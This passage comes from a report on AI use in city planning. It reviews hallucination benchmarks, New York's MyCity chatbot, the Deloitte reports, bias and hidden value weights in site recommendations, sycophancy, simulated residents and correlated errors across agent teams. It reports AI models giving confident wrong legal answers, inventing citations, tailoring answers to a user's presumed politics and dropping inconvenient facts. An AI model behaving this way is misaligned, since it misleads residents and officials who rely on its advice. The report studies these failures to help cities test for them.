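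Artificial Analysis also measures how often models guess on factual questions across a broad range of topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly; the model declined to answer the rest. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, gave rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

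These percentages cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, so out of every 100 questions it got about 5 wrong and declined about 37. If it had guessed as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra, it would have given about 25 wrong answers. The older Argon answered only 48% correctly but gave about 2 wrong answers per 100, so Google's newer model knows more but also misinforms slightly more often. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses much more readily than Gemini 4 Carbon despite having the second-highest accuracy of any model on this test, so a city can't infer from a model's accuracy how it will behave when it doesn't know the answer. For a permit desk, that behavior may matter more than accuracy, because an applicant whose question is declined has to phone the office, whereas one who is given a wrong setback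 may have to redraw the plans.

Tests on planning itself have mostly used exam questions. *UrbanPlanBench* (2025) took its questions from China's qualification exam for planners, and *PlanGPT* (2024) used similar material. In the PlanGPT tests, GPT-4, now several generations old, scored 63.2% on 418 questions from a public test and 55.3% on about 3,500 questions that the researchers assembled themselves. They treated a large gap like this as a warning sign that the public score may be too high, because a model's training text may have included the public questions and their answers.

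Deng and colleagues built a larger framework in 2026, with 405 scenarios based on US and Chinese planning exams and university courses. They tested 25 models, most of them small enough for a planning department to run on its own computers. The models averaged 89.6% on recalling facts, 76.2% on applying knowledge to a case and 55.3% on understanding how concepts relate. The researchers conclude that models have memorised planning textbooks without firmly understanding them.

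That may be true, but each level also had its own question format. Recall questions had one right option, while understanding questions required the model to pick out every correct statement, which is harder for anyone. The "analyse" questions, where models averaged 81.8%, asked whether a statement was true, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The results therefore can't show whether lower scores came from weak understanding or from harder questions.

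The same study compared US and Chinese planning contexts. Models from US developers scored an average of 13.6 points higher in the US context, while models from Chinese developers did about equally well in both. Deng and colleagues attribute this to training data, which is consistent with the idea that models apply rules from the places best covered in that data. But three of the eight US models account for most of the gap, and the gap for the other five averaged only about 3 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 43.9 points. It scored 40.7% on Chinese recall questions where much smaller models scored above 90%, which looks more like trouble with the answer format than ignorance of Chinese planning.

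Written answers are closer to what a planner would ask for. Qiu and colleagues had Hong Kong architects and fire engineers grade five models' answers to open questions about the fire code, without telling them which model wrote each answer. A fully accurate answer scored 100, one that left out critical information 60, one with fabricated content 30, and one that fundamentally misunderstood the regulation 0. The models averaged between 57 and 65. Those averages could come from many answers with omissions or from a mixture of excellent and terrible ones, so they don't show what share of the answers were right. The researchers also capped answers at 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 words, which may have forced some omissions. All five models are older than those a city would buy today.

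The researchers dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts' ratings differed too much. A single confident answer to such a question misleads the reader, even if one of the experts would have agreed with it.

### Maps and site plans

Much of a planning file consists of drawings, and even the best models are weak at reading them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, which test whether a model that solves a task once can solve it every time.

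The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family of question variants counted only if the model answered it correctly and consistently across variants and repeated tries. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people can answer reliably, also found consistent weaknesses.

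Reviewing a site plan involves operations similar to counting mugs. The reviewer has to count parking spaces, match each dimension to the right line and follow a property boundary past other lines that cross it. If a model assigns a 15-foot setback to the wrong side of the lot, its conclusion will be wrong even if every later check is done correctly. CivCheck's AI can make this kind of error when it reads an applicant's drawings.

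Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had already failed, and they tested models without specialised software for plans, so the 73% figure shouldn't be read as the share of a planning office's errors that would come from drawings. Cities also often have the information shown in drawings as data. If a parcel database already holds a lot's dimensions, it makes more sense to look them up than to have a model measure a picture.

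### Testing a model on one city's law

A high score on any of these tests is weak evidence that a model knows the code of a particular city. Artificial Analysis's questions cover a broad range of subjects, and planning exams cover theory and national practice. Even LegalBench, a set of 162 legal tasks for AI, contains no task on local ordinances, according to Peskoff and colleagues. They plan to release about 7,000 of their local codes only to researchers who sign an agreement, because they fear the text will otherwise end up in training data and spoil future tests.

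A model's average accuracy across many cities wouldn't show how accurate it is on a particular city's code either. It could do well on New York's code, which lawyers and journalists often discuss online, and badly on Kingsland's. When a council amends its code, earlier test results may no longer hold for the amended parts.

A city can get better evidence fairly cheaply by testing the model on questions its own staff have recently answered and comparing the answers. The sample should include rules that changed last year and lots where state law overrides the city's, since easy questions will mostly confirm that the search works. It should also contain more than 100 questions. A model with a true error rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of answering 100 questions correctly, so a perfect score wouldn't rule out that error rate, which would misinform hundreds of people a year in a busy office.

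### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released the MyCity chatbot, built on Microsoft's AI, for small business owners. In March 2024, an investigation by The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, and the local outlet THE CITY found that the chatbot frequently advised businesses to break the law. In one test, which Quartz recounts, reporters asked whether landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance, and the chatbot answered no. With some exceptions, turning such tenants away has been illegal in New York since 2008, and the city's own website had the correct information.

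The chatbot's answer would have been correct in much of the United States, where private landlords can generally refuse housing vouchers unless a state or local law forbids it. The chatbot appears to have applied a rule from another place, though outside observers can't rule out an outdated rule or a guess. The city had already published the correct answer, so the error was not due to a lack of documents. Users were unlikely to notice it because people who ask a city's chatbot about the law usually don't already know it, whereas a planner reading a bad draft might catch its mistakes.

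Days after the investigation appeared, the city decided to leave the chatbot on its official website (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*, Associated Press). Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that it had problems and argued that it needed real-world use to improve (The Markup, 2024). Real users do ask things that testers don't think of, but the city could have collected their questions and had staff review the answers before anyone acted on them. Seattle did something similar when it ran CivCheck on past applications.

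The chatbot was still running when Adams left office. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (January 30, 2026) reported that his successor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down. Mamdani called it "unusable" and said ending it would help close a budget gap.

### The Wellington staffing report

False statements can also reach a city through its consultants. In August 2025 the new chief executive of Wellington City Council, in New Zealand, commissioned Deloitte to review the council's staffing. The NZ$435,000 report came out that November and concluded that the council had 330 more staff than it needed, and that removing those positions would cut staffing by 18.5%, according to NEWS WIRE's *Wellington mayor says large chunks of the $435,000 Deloitte staffing report* (2026). Deloitte had double-counted current employees with vacant roles, Radio New Zealand reported in a story carried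 by IT Brief's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026). Council papers also showed a $21.5 million overstatement, NEWS WIRE reported.

On September 1, 2026, Wellington's mayor, Andrew Little, said in a radio interview that AI had written "large chunks" of Deloitte's report, without specifying how much or which sections. *Wellington Council's $435K Deloitte Report Had AI Writing* (Cross, 2026) says the report's fine print warned that its assumptions needed validation and that readers should not rely on it for decisions. It adds that Deloitte has not offered a refund. Such a warning is reasonable for a first estimate, but a council generally pays for a staffing review to help it make decisions about staff.

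Even if Little is right about the text, AI may not have caused the errors. People counted the same employee twice in spreadsheets before chatbots existed, and a consultant may have got the calculation wrong and used AI only to write the prose around it. Kingsland's chat logs show which clauses came from ChatGPT. For Wellington, Deloitte would have to show which parts AI drafted and who checked the figures.

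Another Deloitte report, written for a Canadian province rather than a city, contains errors that look much more like a model's. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), it proposed ways to deal with a shortage of nurses and doctors, and cited several studies that don't exist under the names of real researchers. A client can catch this by looking up every reference before paying. Finding the double counting in Wellington required comparing the report with the council's own staff records.

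## Bias and hidden value choices in recommendations

An AI agent's report can steer a council towards a decision it didn't know it was making, even if every sentence is accurate. Suppose a city asks an agent to compare two sites for a new health clinic. The agent might rate one site too low because of the neighbourhood's reputation. This is bias, a consistent error for or against a particular group or place. Or it might recommend the site with the shorter average journey over the one that poorer residents can reach more easily, without mentioning that it had put one goal above the other. That recommendation settles a question on which reasonable people disagree. The agent might also favour a site because the request mentioned that the mayor likes it. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want.

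Better data can reduce a bias, but it cannot determine how many minutes of travel a city should accept for a fairer location. The table shows how each problem could arise in the clinic recommendation.

| Where it enters | Bias | Hidden value choice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages describe one neighbourhood mainly through its crime | Topics that people argue about online get more attention than quieter ones | Human raters gave higher marks to answers that agreed with them |
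| City records | Complaint logs show more need where residents complain more | The city measures travel times in detail and access to care hardly at all | Past reports mostly supported what the council of the day wanted |
| Objective | A target of few missed appointments penalises areas with unreliable buses | A formula gives each goal a weight | The vendor tunes the agent to earn high ratings from staff |
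| Prompt | The neighbourhood's name brings in its reputation | The word "efficient" picks one goal over another | The request mentions the mayor's preference |

City records can be biased even when they look neutral. If residents of one district report every broken streetlight and residents of another have stopped reporting them, an agent that reads the complaint log will find more need in the first. The American Planning Association's *Ethics of AI-Enhanced Planning* (2025) warns that AI trained on past behaviour can repeat and amplify existing biases. It adds that tools for identifying redevelopment areas could speed up rent rises and displace residents. Such a tool may correctly predict where land values will rise, in which case the harm comes from the goal the city gave it.

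### Who sets the weight

Suppose the agent scores the clinic sites from 0 to 1 on two goals. Site A gets 0.9 for travel time and 0.4 for equity, which here means how well it serves people with the least access to care. Site B gets 0.6 and 0.8. If *w* is the weight on travel time and 1 − *w* the weight on equity, the totals are

A = 0.9*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) = 0.4 + 0.5*w*

B = 0.6*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.2*w*

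A wins only when 0.7*w* is greater than 0.4, which means *w* must be above about 0.57. As with the housing and sunlight plans earlier, whoever sets the weight decides the outcome, and few council members could say whether their own *w* is 0.55 or 0.60.

Equal weights don't make a recommendation neutral, because the result also depends on how the agent turns facts into scores. With equal weights, B wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If the agent measured equity on a scale that gave B 0.6 instead of 0.8, A would win by 0.65 to 0.60, even though neither site had changed.

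An agent that picks *w* unasked has made a political decision, even though it holds no office. The weight determines who gets a nearby clinic, and no fact about the sites could prove that 0.60 is the right one. Human analysts have picked weights for decades, and their choices were often political for the same reason. *Learning-Based Multi-Criteria Decision Making Model for Sawmill Location Problems* (2026) notes that weights in site selection often come from expert surveys, earlier studies or the researchers' own assessment.

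A report that recommends only site A decides for the council how much weight travel time should get. The council can make that decision itself if the report states that A is better for anyone who gives travel time more than 57% of the weight and B is better for everyone else, which takes almost no extra work to add. When one site scores higher on both goals, the weight doesn't matter.

Researchers can estimate the weight a model gives a criterion even if the model never states it. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), LLM agents choose between pairs of plans for a hospital emergency department that differ in waiting time and opening hours. They see each pair in both orders. For each combination of model and assigned role, a logistic regression predicts the probability of each choice from the differences between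 the plans, which gives the implied trade-off. A city could run the same test with pairs of clinic sites before relying on a model's recommendations.

*EconEvals* (2025) has LLMs assign workers to tasks for a company, with instructions to maximise revenue and keep pay equal but no guidance on how to balance the two. Some developers openly let an LLM decide how much each criterion counts. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) has an LLM simulate a panel of experts and weight ten criteria for judging cybersecurity training facilities, because consulting real experts takes too long. The method checks whether the weights are consistent with one another, but the people affected might still reject a consistent set.

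Recommended priorities can differ greatly between models given the same question. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, running each model six times per country. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6% on average, while GPT-4o gave them 7.9%. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24% across six runs of the same prompt, so an official who ran it once would have got a figure that depended heavily on chance.

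All four models gave pensions far less than the 40–45% that European countries typically spend on them. In the Spanish case, they gave housing about 8.7%, compared with a real share of about 2%. The researchers suggest that models reflect what people talk about more than what governments pay for. That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. The models also had to fund education, justice and the environment, which were among the twelve areas, while the real shares add up to most of the budget without them. Actual spending isn't a correct answer either, since many Spaniards might want more spent on housing. These problems don't explain the differences between models as easily, because every model got the same prompt.

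### Bias against places

It is hard to find direct tests of whether LLMs give worse land-use or siting advice for poorer or minority neighbourhoods. The closest experiments concern street safety, restaurants and house-hunting. For house-hunting, *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) tests for racial steering in four US cities by comparing a neighbourhood's racial make-up with how often models recommend it to people of the same race. Such results may not apply to planning.

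In *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) asked seven LLMs to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Los Angeles and Chicago, from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). They gave each model the neighbourhood's name, its coordinates or both. With coordinates alone, six of the seven models gave almost the same rating everywhere, so nearly all the variation in their ratings came from the name. That variation partly reflected real differences in safety, since most models gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more recorded violent crime.

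In Los Angeles, ratings also fell as the share of Hispanic residents rose, even after the researchers controlled for crime and income. If two neighbourhoods had equal crime and income but one was 11% Hispanic and the other 78%, GPT-4o-mini would rate the second 1.14 points lower, and Qwen2.5-14B would rate it 1.62 points lower. The same test wasn't possible in Chicago, because the share of Black residents and the crime rate are too closely correlated there (0.75) to separate their effects.

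When Nguyen and Lin put the real crime figures in GPT-4o-mini's prompt, the penalty remained in Los Angeles. Hiding the neighbourhood's name removes the bias, but also the accurate information. A city that already has crime data would do better to use it directly than to ask a model for an impression. Newer models may not solve the problem. DeepSeek V4, one of the most recent tested, had the largest average gap (2.30 points) across 28 pairs of Los Angeles neighbourhoods with similar crime rates, although the pairs weren't matched on income.

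Cities could also use decision models, a kind of language model that picks from a list of labels, such as "urgent" and "routine", instead of writing text. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) asked six of these models to rate the intelligence, work ethic, morality, likability and attractiveness of residents at 2,000 locations worldwide. Location is not evidence of these traits, so an unbiased model would give every place the same rating or a random one. All six gave lower ratings to residents of places with higher infant mortality, which the researchers used as a proxy for poverty. The models had mostly inherited this bias from the LLMs that their developers adapted to make them.

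OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna rated almost every place about 5 out of 10 on intelligence, which made it look nearly unbiased, but the small differences between its scores still correlated with infant mortality. Those differences would matter if a city used such scores to rank sites, because a ranking depends only on which score is higher, however small the gap.

Recommendations can also be biased by leaving places out. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five LLMs for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five US cities, using 320 invented user profiles. On average, 31.1% of the suggestions didn't match any real local restaurant. When the researchers supplied a list of 100 real restaurants and asked for ten, the models invented almost none. Yet an average of 41.5% of the listed restaurants were never suggested for any profile,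 and nearly a fifth were left out by all five models. Retrieving a complete list of community groups would likewise stop a planning agent from inventing one, but wouldn't ensure that it ever suggested consulting the smaller ones.

The models ignored more restaurants in neighbourhoods with fewer online reviews, but a neighbourhood's median income had no significant link with how many they ignored. The user's income clearly affected the recommendations, however. Customers spent more than twice as much at the restaurants suggested to the highest-income profiles as at those suggested to the lowest-income profiles. Some of that difference is sensible tailoring, but a gap of about $13 per transaction remained after the researchers gave every profile the same generous budget.

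Bias also seems to depend on how much judgement a case requires. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) analysed 19,800 outputs from eleven models that assessed emergency calls. Bias by race, gender or religious appearance emerged when the call left the severity unclear, and largely disappeared when it was obvious. If planning works the same way, rezoning decisions are more prone to bias than building permits that staff must issue to anyone who meets fixed rules. The audit also found stronger racial bias in English and stronger gender bias in Mandarin, so a city that serves residents in several languages should test for bias in each one.

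### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers tune models on human ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes two stages. If raters favour answers that accept their premise, the program trained to predict their ratings gives agreeable answers higher scores. Further training then pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. The paper proves that sycophancy grows when agreeable answers are overrepresented among those that score highest.

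A model may tailor its answer to a user's presumed politics even if the user hasn't expressed a view. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models short news items based on 450 US policy dilemmas and asked for commentary. They added a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, both or neither. A panel of three LLMs, two of which were also among the 13, scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Given only the description, all 13 models shifted towards the politics they associated with it, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 by as much as 9 points. The models that shifted most in response to a description tended to shift least in response to a stated opinion, and Kimi-K2.5 moved away from the user's opinion. A city that tested for only one of these effects could easily choose a model that is prone to the other.

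Stating the user's opinion also raised the share of answers that omitted one side's facts or arguments, from 9% to 28%. For a council this is probably worse than a change of tone, because omissions are hard to spot. These figures are approximate, since the judging models' scores agreed only moderately with human ratings in a check of 100 answers. The prompt also told each model that it was writing for the user described, which may have encouraged some tailoring.

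Sycophantic advice can still help people. In the experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), although the model was measurably sycophantic, people who consulted it made less polarised decisions on average, and more accurate ones where a right answer existed. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the effect on polarisation. Users also became more confident in their final choices, which helps only if those choices are good. According to the paper, the results might be worse where people's identity or ego is at stake. A rezoning fight in one's own town could well be such a case. A planner can easily check for sycophancy by submitting the same request twice, saying once that the mayor prefers the eastern site and once that the mayor prefers the western one, and comparing which facts appear in each answer.

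### Simulated residents

Public hearings mostly attract people with the time and motivation to attend. Some researchers propose adding simulated residents, which are LLMs prompted to answer as, say, a 34-year-old renter with two children. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) reviews several such systems and argues that they can bring in many perspectives and make planning more inclusive. In *LiPUP-MA* (2024), simulated residents live in a planned district, and software revises the land uses in response to their experiences. The paper leaves comparing the simulated feedback with real surveys to future work.

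Simulating public input with AI is most appealing for people whom hearings rarely reach, such as night-shift workers or the future tenants of unbuilt housing. A planner who can't survey them for every proposal could at least get a rough idea of their objections, but only if the simulated answers resemble those of real people.

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared residents simulated by eight models with 843 real US respondents. The respondents had rated their support, on a scale from 1 to 4, for an affordable housing development 2 miles from home and for one an eighth of a mile away. Their support was 0.465 points lower on average for the nearer project, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among owners than among renters. One model, Qwen 2.5 14B, came close to that difference, with 0.242. Llama 3.1 8B reversed the difference, and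 Mistral 7B's simulated residents preferred the nearer project.

Qwen's success came partly from errors that cancelled out. It understated the difference between owners and renters among Republicans (0.044 points, compared with a real difference of 0.335) and overstated it among independents (0.500, compared with 0.326). Its simulated residents also agreed with each other far too much, and within a typical group, such as Democratic renters, their answers varied only about a tenth as much as real people's. Asking about the nearer project first changed Qwen's difference between owners and renters by 0.367 points, more than the difference itself.

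A council that relied on Qwen would therefore have learned roughly how owners and renters differ overall, but it would have badly misjudged Republican owners and learned almost nothing about the disagreement within each group. The test shows why matching an average isn't enough, although all eight models were small (7 to 14 billion parameters) and today's leading models may do better.

Real data can improve a simulation. Bougie, Ye and Watanabe (2026), in *CityReal*, warn that agents given only a prompt may reproduce the model's own assumptions about people instead of the behaviour of the population they represent. The researchers adjusted 3,000 simulated Tokyo residents to match real statistics, and the residents' simulated activities closely matched a national survey of how people spend their day. But a conventional statistical model trained on real activity data was slightly better than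 the simulation at predicting answers to a well-being survey. A city with enough data to calibrate simulated residents may not need them for that kind of prediction.

Even a perfect simulation of residents would be open to the criticism that simulated people cannot consent or object. A public hearing does more than gather opinions. A resident can bring photographs of a flooded basement, change her mind after a neighbour speaks, or say that the city is asking the wrong question. If the council ignores her, she can appeal or vote against its members. A model can generate the text of an objection, but no resident has made that objection or authorised the model to speak for her.

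Simulated residents seem defensible for deciding which questions to ask and which groups to visit, but not as a replacement for asking real residents. Councils and surveys also stand in for people who never agreed to be represented, but voters can remove a council, and survey respondents at least give their own views.

LLMs can also widen participation without simulating anybody. In *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), participants voted on aspects of a city proposal and talked to two LLM guides, one meant to explain the facts and the other to help people clarify their own views. They could then send comments to the city. Approval averaged 84% across six aspects of the proposal, so this was an easy case, and the paper acknowledges that a more divisive project would be a better test.

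### Summaries of real comments

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult, which uses AI to list themes and then tag each response with those it contains. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool on a live Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures. The consultation was national, but the task is much like sorting public comments on a rezoning. Six expert reviewers checked every response and corrected the tags.

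Reviewers left the tags unchanged for 60% of responses. The average F1 score, which penalises both missing and wrong tags, was 0.76 out of 1. For example, if Consult tags a response with themes A and B and the reviewer adds C, that response scores 0.8. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, so Consult matched reviewers nearly as closely as they matched each other. However, the reviewers saw Consult's tags before choosing their own, which probably raised the agreement. The team that built Consult also produced the evaluation.

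Consult was much weaker at identifying points that its list of themes didn't cover. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", which means they saw a reason in a comment that Consult had marked as having none. Part of the gap came from reviewers using "Other" by mistake. The reviewers also later felt that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's longer first list, which the sign-off process had cut down.

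Makinson and colleagues stress that the ranking of themes hardly changed, and that rankings matter most for policy. On their example question, no theme moved more than one place, but the top two swapped. Consult put theme A ahead of theme B by 318 to 277, and after review B led by 329 to 250. For a rezoning, a ranking may also be the wrong thing to measure. If one resident out of 400 knows that a buried stream crosses the lot, that comment matters more than the hundredth complaint about parking, and it is the kind of comment a fixed list of themes can miss. New York's Voice to Vision links its summaries to the original comments, so readers can check what a summary includes, but the links don't direct them to what it leaves out.

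Counting themes also makes a consultation easier to flood. Officials can spot a form letter because every copy has the same wording, but one person with an LLM can produce a hundred letters that differ in tone, length and personal detail. With Consult's original counts, 42 extra comments that mentioned B and not A would have put B first. It is unclear how often people flood city consultations this way.

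Trying to detect machine-written text would be a poor defence against fake comments, because a resident who writes little English may use an LLM to express her own view. Planners would do better to check that a real person submitted each comment, for instance by confirming an address, and to judge comments by their content. A planner learns little more from forty-two letters about traffic than from one, unless some of them mention a junction that the traffic study left out.

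## How an error passes through agents and offices

An agent drafting the staff report for a corner lot can turn one mistake into several. Suppose it fails to subtract the strip reserved for road widening from the lot's area, and calculates that the code allows forty-four apartments instead of forty. It then bases the parking requirement, the traffic estimate and the sewer calculation on forty-four. The planner copies the number into a summary for the planning commission, and a council member quotes it at the hearing. Everyone after the first step may do their work correctly and still get a wrong result.

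This is error propagation, the passage of an error from the step where it arose into later steps that rely on it. Three other terms describe how errors build up or escape notice along the way:

- Accumulation: a longer task gives more chances for an error. A report that takes twenty steps will usually contain more mistakes than one that takes five, even if no mistake affects another.
- Amplification: one error causes others or grows as it travels, as the apartment count did.
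- Correlated error: several people or models make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Two agents that both take the height limit for R-3 districts from a neighbouring city will approve each other's work.

Shortening a task gives errors less chance to accumulate, and checking the early figures that everything else depends on limits the amplification of errors. Neither step does much to reduce correlated errors, and catching those requires a checker that works from different information.

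### The chance that no error survives

Suppose each step of a task produces an error with probability *e*, and a check after each step catches a share *d* of those errors. As with the reviewed drafts earlier, a step leaves a surviving error with probability *e*(1 − *d*), so the chance that it leaves none is 1 − *e*(1 − *d*). If the steps are independent, the chance that no error survives *n* steps is the product of *n* such terms:

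(1 − *e*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

Small error rates add up quickly over many steps. If each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error and nobody checks the work, at least one error survives in about 10% of five-step tasks, 33% of twenty-step tasks and 64% of fifty-step tasks. If checks catch 80% of errors, the figure for twenty steps falls to about 8%. To get it below 1%, the checks would have to catch about 97.5% of errors.

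How much a second checker helps depends on *s*, the share of the first checker's misses that it catches. If the first checker catches a share *d* of all errors, the two together catch *d* + (1 − *d*)*s*. If each catches 80% and their misses are independent, *s* is also 80%, the pair catches 96%, and at least one error survives in only 1.6% of twenty-step tasks. But if the second checker mostly misses the same errors, *s* might be 10%. The pair then catches 82%, and at least one error survives in 7.0% of tasks, compared with 7.7% for the first checker alone. In both cases the second checker would score 80% if the city tested it by itself, so the city can't tell from that score whether the checker is worth paying for.

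The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate and every check the same catch rate. This is easy to fix by multiplying together a different term for each step. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is a more serious problem because a model that has picked up the wrong city's code will tend to go wrong at every step that uses it. When errors cluster like this, fewer reports contain any, but those that do contain many more. If all twenty steps go wrong together or not at all, only 2% of unchecked reports contain an error, and each of those contains twenty.

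The formula also assumes that nobody corrects an error later. In practice, a traffic engineer may find an estimate implausibly high and trace it back to the apartment count, so the formula overestimates how many errors remain. It underestimates harm because it counts a misspelt street name and a missing flood warning as one error each and ignores amplification. It is more useful for comparing two ways of organising the work than for predicting how many of a city's reports will be wrong.

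### Models that share mistakes

Having one model check another is the cheapest second check, so it matters how often different models make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on questions that included 305 multiple-choice items with four options each. When models got an item wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, compared with about 33% if two models had picked at random among the three wrong options.

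A majority vote of all 15 models didn't overcome this. It got 84.3% of the items right, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. Some of the models were weak (the worst scored 57.7%), but voting would still have helped far more if their errors had been independent.

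At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the items. If 15 people guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is very weak evidence that a city could nearly always find the right answer by asking enough models. The city would also have to work out which models to believe.

The 87% figure may be somewhat too high. A single legal expert reviewed the questions in most areas of law, and Manrique and colleagues did not measure how often two experts would have agreed. If some answers in the key are wrong, models that agreed on a "wrong" option may have been right. But a large share of the models' errors would have to be of this kind to bring the figure close to 33%.

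The study also suggests that an error rate of 2% per step is optimistic for legal work that relies on a model's memory. At the best model's error rate of 9.5%, a model answering five legal questions would get at least one wrong about 39% of the time. Models did worse when they had to write answers in their own words, and only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct. Letting the models search the law would probably have helped.

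Models can share errors even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on the questions that both had answered incorrectly. Two related models from Meta gave the same wrong answer to 97% of those questions. A Google model and one from a company called Writer agreed on 99.87% of theirs, even though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A city that buys a drafting agent from one vendor and a checking agent from another could therefore end up with two nearly identical models.

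More accurate models also tended to agree more when they were wrong. So if a city upgrades both its drafting agent and its checking agent, it may get fewer errors overall, but the checker may miss a larger share of those that remain. An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. Every model chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 of the 37 did so on six others. Such agreement may sometimes mean the answer key is wrong, which is another reason to check the source when models disagree with the key.

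For many planning errors, a checker with different information is more useful than one with a different model. A checking agent that gets the lot's buildable area from the parcel database can catch the error in the apartment count, even if it runs on the same model as the drafting agent. If it only rereads the draft, it will probably confirm that the parking total is right for forty-four apartments and miss that forty-four is the wrong number.

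### Errors in teams of agents

A team of agents, such as the proposed "agentic AI urban planner", can check its own work, but it also has more places where one agent relies on another.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest controlled test of this so far. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and software combines their outputs. In a decentralised team, agents exchange messages as equals. In a centralised team, everything goes through a coordinating agent, which checks results before combining them. A hybrid team has a coordinator, but the other agents can also message each other directly. The study tested 260 configurations using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each arrangement the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The six sets of tasks covered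 web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and command-line work.

Independent teams amplified errors in the recorded steps of their work 17.2 times, while centralised teams still amplified them 4.4 times. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the centralised teams' coordinator, which intercepts some mistakes before they reach the final output. These multipliers apply to errors during the work, so a city can't use them to predict how often its final reports will be wrong. If a single agent fails 10% of the time, for example, a team can't fail 17 times as often. The comparison between the two designs is more useful, and it suggests that a person or system should check each agent's contribution before another agent uses it.

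Whether a team did better than a single agent depended on the task. In financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts of a question, a centralised team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. Decentralised teams did 9.2% better at web browsing. In game planning, where each move limits the next, every kind of team did worse, by between 39% and 70%. These are relative changes, so if a single agent succeeded 40% of the time, a team would succeed about 72% of the time in the best case and 12% in the worst.

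Teams of agents do worse on sequential tasks partly because agents lose details when they compress what they know into messages. The teams tested also shared a fixed computing budget, which left each agent less to work with when a task needed many tools. Giving every agent a full budget might reduce a city's performance losses, but it would cost more. Adding agents also tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than 45% of a task correctly. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more tasks.

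The researchers also fitted a statistical model to predict how well a given arrangement will perform. The fit was modest, with a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373, meaning the model explained about 37% of the variation in results it hadn't seen during fitting. It was better at predicting which arrangement would perform best, and picked the right one for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. A planning office could use it as a rough guide to which design to try first, but not to forecast accuracy.

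None of the six sets of tasks is municipal, and a rezoning report involves both parallel and sequential work. Separate agents could describe traffic, water supply and fire access at the same time, much as city departments do now. But the estimate of car trips depends on the number of apartments, which depends on the lot area, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest giving that sequence of calculations to a single agent. Someone should check the lot area before any other work starts.

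### The invented match in Birmingham

People can pass on an AI error as easily as agents can. In 2025, police in Birmingham, England, sent false statements from an AI search to the city council's Safety Advisory Group, which was deciding whether to let visiting fans attend Aston Villa's November 6 football match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. In this group, the police and other local bodies advise on conditions for a stadium's safety certificate. On October 16 it advised Aston Villa to give the visiting fans no tickets, which is rare in English football.

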